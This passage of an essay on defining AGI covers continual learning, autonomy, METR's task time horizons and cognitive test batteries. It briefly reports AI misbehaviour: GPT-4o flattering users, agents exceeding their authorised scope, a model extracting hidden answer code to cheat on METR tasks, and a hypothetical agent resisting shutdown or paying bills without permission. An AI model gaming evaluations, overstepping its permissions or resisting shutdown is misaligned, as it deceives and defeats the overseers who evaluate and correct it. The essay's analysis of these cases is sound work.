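Even if forgetting were solved, a system in use would often have very little to learn from. A user may state a preference only once, in a short message, and training repeatedly on that message can ruin the model's general abilities. Lin and colleagues had to paraphrase each fact to get enough training material. In a second experiment, they trained the model on varied rewritings of 1,824 Wikipedia passages. With full finetuning or LoRA, the model learned much more from these than from the single facts, but it still forgot more than with the sparse method.

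Experience can also be misleading. A customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and said that a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Even accurate feedback may not be detailed enough. An agent that takes forty steps and learns only that the result was wrong still has to find out which step to change. If it stores a wrong guess in its memory, that guess will affect what it does next, and Hou and colleagues warn that such errors can reinforce themselves.

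Continual learning also faces a practical obstacle, because a company that tests a model before releasing it has to test it again whenever the weights change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume that the model stays the same.

### Notes, modules and weight updates

Most systems in use avoid these problems by leaving the weights alone and storing what they learn as text or code. Retrieval is part of learning when the agent writes entries of its own, but not when it only reads from a fixed manual. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes a small program for each skill it masters and reuses it later. Such collections need upkeep because old notes become wrong or crowd out useful ones. A system called MemoryBank therefore gradually discards notes unless they prove important. Summarising notes is also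 risky, because an agent may later undo an improvement if the summary left out the reason for it.

Other approaches change only some of a model's weights. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, presented in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and produce a LoRA module for it without the usual training on that document. Test-time training updates some of the model's weights while the model is in use. In one version, the model answers a question many times, treats its most common answer as correct and learns from that. This needs no teacher, but it can reinforce a mistake the model makes often. Jessy Lin, who led the sparse memory experiments, has since co-founded Engram, which aims to write a team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

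Reinforcement learning also seems to cause less forgetting than training on other people's answers. Hou and colleagues explain that the model practises on its own answers, so training tends to find solutions close to what it already does. They describe a more general trade-off between weights, stored notes and context. Notes take fewer resources to write than weights and are easier to inspect, and context takes fewer still, but the system recalls what it has learned less reliably from notes or context than from weights.

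Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much notes improve an agent's work. The agent dealt with bank customers, played by another model, and succeeded if the bank's records were correct at the end. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times. With or without memory, it could search about 700 policy documents. In the memory conditions, it also wrote down a lesson after each attempt, in the form "when this happens, do that", and could search its lessons later. After a failure, it was told either just that it had failed or also which actions would have been right.

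| Model | What the agent learned from | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | nothing, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | verdict only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | nothing, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

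With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 successes in the first round to 48 in the fourth. Mistral Large went from 9 to 23, but its gains were less stable. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time.

The corrections contained the right actions, so the agent may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that each model also did better when it read the other's notes. Mistral Large reached 28.9 percent with Sonnet's notes, well above its score with its own. But a stored answer would help any model that read it, so this result doesn't show that the notes contained anything more. The first round is more informative because it tested the agent on tasks it had never seen. By the end of that round the agent had lessons from most of the other tasks, yet it did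 about as well on new ones as an agent with no memory. The notes improved its second attempt at a task but had no measurable effect on its first. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the tasks have too little in common for one to help with another.

The result also needs repeating because the three researchers work for a company that makes the memory software, they ran each condition once, and the feedback was always accurate, which it wouldn't be in a real bank.

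### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues would not count such an agent's success as evidence of good memory. They define long-term memory storage as the ability to acquire, consolidate and store new information from recent experience, and test it with questions like "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. People still use these models for long projects by putting whole collections of documents into the context window or connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because the system uses a strength in one ability to cover for a weakness in another and so looks more general than it is.

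They object to long contexts because these are expensive, strain the model's attention and won't be enough for work that builds up over days or weeks. They think searching a database for facts hides two weaknesses. The first is that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, which search makes up for. The second is that the model has no memory of its own experience that it can update, and in their view search distracts from this.

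Others think a system should be judged by whether it performs. Hou and colleagues report the view that continual learning is a problem of building systems, and that a combination of models, memory and search will eventually behave just like something that learns. Burnell and colleagues, who favour testing whole systems, point out that the brain is also made up of different but connected modules. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, argues that today's systems are already AGI and will keep improving without continual learning, though continual learning may one day produce a different kind of AI.

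Much of this disagreement disappears if the tests last long enough. If long contexts fail on work that takes weeks, a test that takes weeks will reveal the failure, and nobody needs to ask how the system remembers. If the system passes, it's hard to see what is illusory about its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a LoRA module that keeps adjusting the weights as a possible remedy, so they can't object to every added part.

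Their warning is still useful because, as with benchmarks, a workaround may succeed on the test and fail elsewhere. If we know an agent relies on its context window, we can look for failures on projects too long to fit in it. It also matters who maintains the workaround. Hou and colleagues argue that when people keep revising an agent's instructions, the system's behaviour improves but the people are the ones learning. In the bookkeeping example, the agent would lose that help if the manager left. The banking agent wrote its own notes, so this objection, at least, doesn't apply to it.

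### A person with amnesia

If general intelligence required continual learning, someone who lost the ability to form new memories would also lose their general intelligence. Henry Molaison came close to losing that ability. In 1953 a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, and afterwards he forgot conversations within minutes. He still did well on intelligence tests and could talk sensibly about many subjects. He also kept some ability to learn. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand only in a mirror, he improved over three days, though each day he did not remember having tried it before.

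So Molaison hadn't lost all of Herd's forms of learning. His episodic memory was the worst affected, while his working memory and his ability to form habits survived.

For a stricter test, suppose that an illness had also destroyed the slower kinds of learning that Molaison still had, leaving him with only his working memory and what he already knew. A language model without a harness is in much the same position. It has the knowledge in its weights and the text in its context window, but nothing moves from the context window into the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this condition to amnesia for that reason.

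This imagined Molaison could still solve a new puzzle or find the flaw in an argument. It would be strange to deny that he was generally intelligent, even though he could never master a field like tax law. His reasoning would depend on what he had learned earlier in life, just as a model's depends on its training. But needing to learn in order to become intelligent doesn't show that a mind must keep learning to remain intelligent.

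Herd is proposing a definition, and he can require learning because he is concerned with what a system may become able to do. This case would count against him if he were instead reporting how people use the word "intelligent". The case also shows that how much an AI system needs to learn depends on how much information it can use at once. A context window holds hundreds of pages, so a model can do work that a person with only working memory could not.

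### An agent with a notebook

An agent with fixed weights could keep excellent notes, consult them whenever they are relevant, and correct them when they turn out to be wrong. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a similar case in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because it serves the same function. By that reasoning, the agent that wrote down the supplier's habit on Monday remembers it on Friday.

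Byrnes denies that notes can replace changes to the weights. In a discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a language model on text from which someone has removed all linear algebra, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. His argument runs roughly as follows:

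1. A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it.
2. The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is.
3. If the weights contain none of these concepts, the model has to work out the whole chain again for every token.
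4. The chain is too long for the number of layers, so the text stays unintelligible.
5. The model's own notes are just more text, so they stay unintelligible too.

A human student would also find the first chapter baffling, but her brain changes as she studies, and after some weeks the same sentences make sense. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back in time, they would hardly help, because her earlier self would still have to do the studying.

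One commenter replied that a model can get past the limit set by its layers by writing down what its last layer works out, which its first layer then takes as input. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit how it reads, and to try another when one doesn't help. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass. The commenter also thought that models might rarely need to learn a whole new field, since they already know so many.

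Nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had run the experiment. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is a guess about how much a model can work out in one pass, and that amount may change as models grow. The banking results show that an agent can learn rules of this kind without changing its weights. But the notes in that experiment used concepts the models already had, such as customers and accounts, so the results don't show whether an agent could learn a new set of concepts this way.

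The bookkeeper's work may require only rules about familiar things, and an agent that learns those rules itself meets the definition of continual learning. Herd's list includes no requirement about where the learning is stored. Finding out whether notes are enough for a particular job would require testing the agent on tasks it has never attempted, after a month and again after a year, to see whether it improves as a new employee does.

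## Autonomy

Someone who says that a company's bookkeeping agent is autonomous could mean any of four things:

- **Ability.** The agent can work without direction. If a manager tells it only to close the month's accounts, it works out the steps, tracks down the missing receipts and finishes the job.
- **Permission.** The company lets it work without direction, for example by allowing it to pay any invoice under $500 without asking.
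- **Propensity.** It tends to act without being asked. It notices an overdue bill of $2,000 and pays it, although nobody told it to.
- **Goals of its own.** It pursues something that nobody gave it as a goal, such as a larger role in the company.

An AI agent's permission to act alone often doesn't match its ability to do so. A company may make a manager approve every payment long after the agent could handle them alone, or let the agent pay bills before it can tell a real invoice from a fake one. An agent that pays an overdue bill without permission may have no goals of its own and may just be pursuing the company's goals too aggressively.

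Ability, permission, propensity and having goals of its own also require different evidence. Tests can show what an agent is able to do, while its instructions and access rights determine what it is permitted to do. Evidence of propensity comes from what the agent does when it could have stopped or asked. It is hardest to establish that an agent has goals of its own, because an observer has to rule out that it was pursuing an assigned goal in an unwelcome way. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents went beyond the scope that their developers had authorised. This is evidence of propensity, but not necessarily of independent goals, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is still pursuing the task.

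### What Herd's definition requires

*Real AGI* defines autonomy mostly as an ability. The system must also have explicit goals and pursue them, so a program that could plan a project but never worked towards anything would not qualify. Permission is irrelevant, so a real AGI would still be one if its developers cut off its internet access.

The definition also doesn't require the system to have its own goals. An agent can invent every subgoal while a user supplies the main goal. In the discussion under his post, Herd says that an AGI that follows instructions is easier to build, and more likely, than one that acts on good values of its own. He evidently counts a system that takes its goals from other people as AGI.

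*The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes a stricter definition by Andrea Roli and colleagues, under which a truly general AI must "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention". By that standard, an agent that could do any job but did only what people asked would not be general.

Herd doesn't list propensity, but he expects it to follow from ability. He jokes that one useful subgoal is to "make sure nobody prevents me from working on my main goal". The bookkeeping agent can't close the accounts if someone switches it off, so if it is good at finding subgoals, it can find this one without any wish to survive for its own sake. But it could also work out that its manager wouldn't want it to resist. Whether it acts on the subgoal depends on how it weighs the subgoal against its manager's wishes, and its ability to find subgoals doesn't determine that.

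### Where other definitions put autonomy

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy in *Levels of AGI* as a choice about deployment. Alongside their levels of performance they set out six levels of autonomy, and they predict how capable a system must be before each arrangement is likely to work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely to work with |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | the person does everything | – |
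| 1. Tool | the person controls the task and hands over dull parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | person and AI agree on goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | the AI leads and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence |

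Morris and colleagues later renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional." In their scheme, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people don't have to use them. They compare this with cars: even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a driving instructor will want one without that ability.

The scheme separates ability from permission well, but it accounts less well for propensity. Morris and colleagues say their top level assumes an agent that behaves as people want without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. This assumption matters a lot, because deployment choices don't determine the autonomy of an agent that ignores the level its developers chose. People can also grant permission too early, since the last column only predicts when an arrangement will succeed.

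Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI, so a system could get a perfect score and still act only when prompted. They include planning as part of reasoning, but define more independent kinds of AI separately. A "self-sustaining AI" can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A "recursive AI" can do all of AI research and development without people, and so produce much better AI systems. Either might arrive before or after AGI.

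Burnell and colleagues include more of the abilities that autonomy requires. Their "executive functions" cover setting and keeping goals, planning, switching between tasks, and inhibitory control, which is the ability to hold back a habitual response when another suits the goal better. They exclude propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, from their ten faculties and treat them as something to measure separately before deployment. Ability and propensity can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, an agent that pays a bill without permission may lack inhibitory control, or it may have that control and not use it.

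Autonomy features most prominently in the definition by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and requires it to combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks only humans currently combine all three. Full AGI would have all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard he admits no single person meets.

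Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes the system having its own goals. The abilities it draws on include agency, or taking actions to pursue goals, and self-direction, or developing goals and pursuing them from internal motivation. He expected agency to be easy to add, giving a 90 percent chance that combining existing models with known techniques would bring it to the human level, and noted that simple wrappers already turn language models into agents. He was less sure how self-direction would arrive, giving a 40 percent chance that it would come from larger versions of the same models, 45 percent from known techniques and 15 percent from new ones.

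Aguirre includes autonomy for a political reason. He wants governments to impose strict liability for harm on developers of systems that are high in all three properties, but not on developers of "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties or has them at a level people can control. Under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, a highly intelligent system that only does what people ask could be AGI, so a campaign against AGI would also oppose that system. Aguirre's definition excludes such systems, so he can recommend them while opposing AGI.

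### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known figures on how much AI agents can do alone come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

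1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
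4. The horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the chance falls. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The agent then has a 50 percent chance at a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance at an eight-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is only 30 minutes, so the reliability that a user needs makes a large difference.

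The curve doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it completes a two-hour task therefore often depends on the particular task rather than on chance.

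The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few to show where it fails.

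Later models have made this problem worse. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating (METR, 2026). It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR based its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 partly on five difficult tasks (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure. The 12-hour figure is therefore imprecise, but it suggests that some agents can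 do roughly a day's well-specified software work.

### What a time horizon says about autonomy

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a longer one, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems still counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

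Success at such a task is good evidence that an agent can work without direction. Nobody tells it which fault to look at next, so it has to set its own subgoals and drop those that don't help. But METR supplies the main goal and a clear criterion of success, so an agent could have a horizon of a month without ever choosing its main goal. In ordinary work, as Lee points out, people may not know what needs doing, and their goals may change along the way.

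The horizon also isn't designed to measure propensity. Two agents might complete exactly the same tasks, even though one stays within its instructions and the other breaks into the scoring system whenever that is quicker. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wanted to measure what the model could do, but the model's tendency to cheat made it hard to tell which successes to count.

Some critics doubt that the horizon is a good guide even to ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In these data, agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the horizon for real work inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail.

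METR agrees with part of this. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, agents do worse on messy tasks, and agents' results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, because an experienced employee would already know the project. The dispute with Naam is mainly about forecasts that treat the chart as a measure of jobs. His evidence suggests that clear goals and automatic scoring are part of the help agents receive, even when nobody directs their steps.

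### A system that only answers questions

Aguirre and Herd would both deny that a system is AGI if it never acts, even if it answers any question as well as the best specialist, learns from every conversation and notices its own mistakes. Such a system sends no messages, runs no experiments and does nothing between questions. It would do almost perfectly on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, apart from unusual tasks such as drawing circles with a mouse. Morris and colleagues could call it a superintelligence in the role of a consultant. Burnell and colleagues would credit it with planning, since it can describe a plan, but give it a lower score for generation, which includes controlling a computer.

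In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, who would sit for hours doing nothing and reported that their minds were empty. They had lost much of their ability to start anything by themselves, but when prompted they could hold a conversation or carry out demanding mental tasks, and some did well on intelligence tests. We would hardly say that they had lost their general intelligence, so it is hard to argue that general intelligence requires a propensity to act.

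Herd suggests, however, that thinking itself may require "mental actions" that move strategically through a space of ideas. To determine whether a mathematical conjecture is true, a system has to decide which simpler result to prove first and when to abandon an approach. These are subgoals that nobody gave it. A system that can answer hard questions therefore has some of what Herd calls autonomy, though it uses it only on its own thoughts and only until it has an answer.

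The system would still need people to run experiments and bring it the results. So the case shows that a mind can be general without acting on the world, but not that it could do everything a person can.

### Proposals for capable AI without agency

Some researchers hope to build something like the question-answering system on purpose. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (2021) holds that general intelligence should be less like a system organised around goals and more like a truth maintenance system, which keeps its beliefs consistent as new information arrives.

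Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that general AI could take the form of many separate services. One might translate, another design circuits, and another develop new services as customers needed them. Each would do a bounded task and stop. Together they could meet Byrnes's criterion of figuring out how to do new things, because one of them would build systems for unfamiliar jobs. But they need not belong to one system or serve one goal, so they would not be an entity in Herd's sense.

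Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Hendrycks's many co-authors, proposed a "Scientist AI" with colleagues in 2025. One part of it would form theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Bengio and colleagues want to train it to explain the world because they fear that training AI to imitate or please people will produce agents that deceive people and protect themselves. The system could help human scientists, and it could check other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

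If either plan worked, it would show that a system can have breadth and skill without goals of its own. Drexler's services would still need to be able to carry out tasks without step-by-step guidance, so his proposal removes less autonomy than Bengio's.

### Turning an answer into an action

The usual reply is that anyone could turn such a system into an agent with a few lines of code. The program queries the system for the action that would best achieve some goal, carries it out, adds the result to the next query and repeats. This would work even if a Scientist AI gave no advice, because the program could query it for the probability of reaching the goal after each possible action and choose the action with the highest probability. The writer Gwern Branwen added in 2016 that people would have strong reasons to do this, because agents earn more than tools and can learn faster by choosing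 what to look at.

The loop is simple, but it needs a system that answers questions very well. With 100 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, too many to ask about one by one, so the system has to identify which are worth considering. GPT-4 did well on many academic exams in 2023, but when programs such as AutoGPT put it in a loop that year, it often repeated itself without making progress. METR's estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4's horizon is consistent with this. The reply is much stronger when a system can answer any question, because that includes "What should I do next?"

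Drexler and Bengio can accept this and still be right that generality doesn't need goals, since the system has none until someone adds the loop. But the reply gives reason to doubt that the system would stay that way. A commenter on *Real AGI* described developers who promise to build two of the necessary components safely and leave out the other two, but don't mention that other groups are building those. He added that the closer a system comes to real AGI, the more it can help other people build the missing components.

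The loop supplies a goal from outside, so it doesn't give the system goals of its own. How much that matters depends on the goal. An agent told to close the month's accounts has little to decide about what counts as success, but one told to make the company thrive has to choose between profit and growth, or between this year and the next ten. Its owner may never have thought about those choices. Aguirre expects self-direction to emerge this way in complex agents with abstract goals.

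## Testing the capacities one by one and combining the scores

Herd gives no tests for his four capacities, so two people could accept his definition and still disagree about whether a particular agent meets it. Psychologists have tested mental abilities in people for more than a century, and two groups of researchers have borrowed from that work to measure AI systems. Each group lists ten abilities and scores a system on all of them. The result is a cognitive profile, or set of separate scores. Anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide how to combine them.

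### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests whose scores are correlated. Suppose a thousand people take forty tests. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on the others, and people who are quick at one matching task tend to be quick at the others, but vocabulary scores predict quickness less well. Psychologists infer that one ability explains the vocabulary scores and another explains the matching scores. After many such studies, they arrived at a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. Kevin McGrew, who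 helped develop the theory, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

The standard is a well-educated adult. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
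| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | summarise the draft a user showed it yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | pick out a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
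| Auditory processing | decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because the version tested couldn't process images or audio. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for inferring a rule from examples, and zero for adaptation. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and learn after each card only whether they were right. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts. One of the test questions is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer is that he never fought there.

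These scores are now old. In August 2026, the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may arrive at different totals. The models of 2026 would probably gain points for reasoning, since they do far better than GPT-5 on the ARC tests, but those results don't show how much they would gain on memory or hearing.

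It is also unclear how many people would pass. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 means mastering every area they test, which takes much more than a college degree. A typical graduate might score 85 or 95, but we can only guess until a large group of graduates has taken the whole battery.

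### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts cover too little of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. Their list of ten faculties draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence tests. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic faculties.

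They propose to measure a system in three stages:

1. The system attempts many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and include some that isolate a single faculty. An independent third party should check the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people attempts the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education.
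3. For each faculty, the researchers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

The rule about tools matters because an AI system with internet access can look up the date of a battle, in which case the task measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

The percentages are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. Such a system beats half of the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, about one person in eleven would be. So most people would fail a standard that required being above the median on every faculty.

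The paper reports no results for real systems, and its three sample profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks too patchy and too exposed to contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions. To get better benchmarks, DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. According to Burnell and colleagues, the contest offered $200,000 for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes the contest's premise as a worry that current benchmarks confuse recall with reasoning.

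One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models act on their own uncertainty. It measures how often a model's behaviour doesn't match its stated confidence. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, reports that they ran the test on eight models with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but gives none of the scores. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes the design of another team's prize-winning benchmark for executive functions. Each benchmark tests part of the framework. None of these accounts contains a full profile, which would also need the human sample and tests for the other faculties.

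### How the batteries compare with Herd's list

| Herd's capacity | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | on-the-spot reasoning | reasoning, problem solving |
| Reflection | no separate ability; avoiding invented facts comes closest | metacognition |
| Autonomy | planning, worth 1 point | executive functions |
| Learning from experience | long-term memory storage | learning, memory |

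Most of what Hendrycks and colleagues measure is irrelevant to whether a system is real AGI in Herd's sense. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. Of the 43 points it lost, 23 were for speed and for seeing, hearing and holding sights and sounds in mind, 13 for reasoning and memory storage, 6 for retrieving what it knows, and 1 for knowledge of culture. Faster hardware and better processing of images and sound could therefore raise its score to 80 without adding anything Herd requires. Conversely, an agent that reasoned well, monitored itself, pursued goals and learned from its work would meet Herd's definition even if it was slow and could handle only text.

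Speed fits especially badly with Herd's account, in which reasoning means taking more time to gain accuracy. A model that thinks for longer may score higher on reasoning but lower on speed. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want evaluators to record it for every task.

Their list comes much closer to Herd's. It covers each of his capacities, and a footnote adds that a robust system should keep learning and retain what it learns. But researchers have been least able to measure the capacities that matter most to Herd. Learning, metacognition and executive functions are among the five faculties for which DeepMind had to ask the public for tests.

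### Whether a pass mark makes it a threshold

Both batteries compare a system's scores with a human standard, so they look like threshold definitions with more parts. Burnell and colleagues add to this impression by saying that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues set an explicit pass mark of 100. In practice, anyone who applies their definition will be waiting for a score to reach that mark, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly were with their $100 billion.

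A capacity definition with a pass mark therefore has the form of a threshold definition. The remaining difference is that its scores are only evidence that a system has the capacities. Under the profit agreement, by contrast, earning the money would have made a system AGI, and no later discovery could have changed that. If an agent passed every memory test and then forgot its main customer within a week, we would conclude that the tests were poor and withdraw the claim that it had the capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by usually treating success on a named dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect graders to switch to better tests as these appear. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile on every faculty.

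We can describe a capacity such as memory by what it enables, without specifying the mechanism behind it. For that reason Burnell and colleagues don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, which are features of human brains that a machine may lack.

They don't always follow the principle. Besides excluding automatic pattern matching from reasoning, they list "thought generation", the production of internal thoughts, and admit that it may be impossible to evaluate. That item would be unnecessary in a list of accomplishments, so its inclusion suggests that they too regard performance as a sign of something else they care about.

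The distinction disappears once a contract or law specifies the tests and the cutoff score. A regulator who writes "90 percent on this battery" into a statute has adopted a threshold, and companies will train their models to reach it or stay just below it.

### Letting strengths make up for weaknesses

Suppose two systems both average 60, but one scores 60 on every capacity while the other does very well on six and very badly on four. Whether they are equally general depends on compensability, which is how far a high score on one capacity can make up for a low score on another. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, evidently wants to limit compensability. He said in February 2026 that today's systems are very good at some things and very poor at others, and that developers must fix this "jagged intelligence" before they reach AGI, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI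 Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

Adding up points, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, lets strengths in some abilities fully offset weaknesses in others. They weight the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights can change the total considerably. GPT-5 would score 44 if memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, and 63 if memory storage counted for nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total, since a system with no memory storage could score 90 points despite having a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

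Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to change the arithmetic instead. The power mean is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, each from 0 to 100, it is

power mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less a high score can compensate for a low one. For two scores of 100 and 25, the arithmetic mean is 62.5, the geometric mean 50, the harmonic mean 40 and the minimum 25. The choice of p affects the result only when the scores differ.

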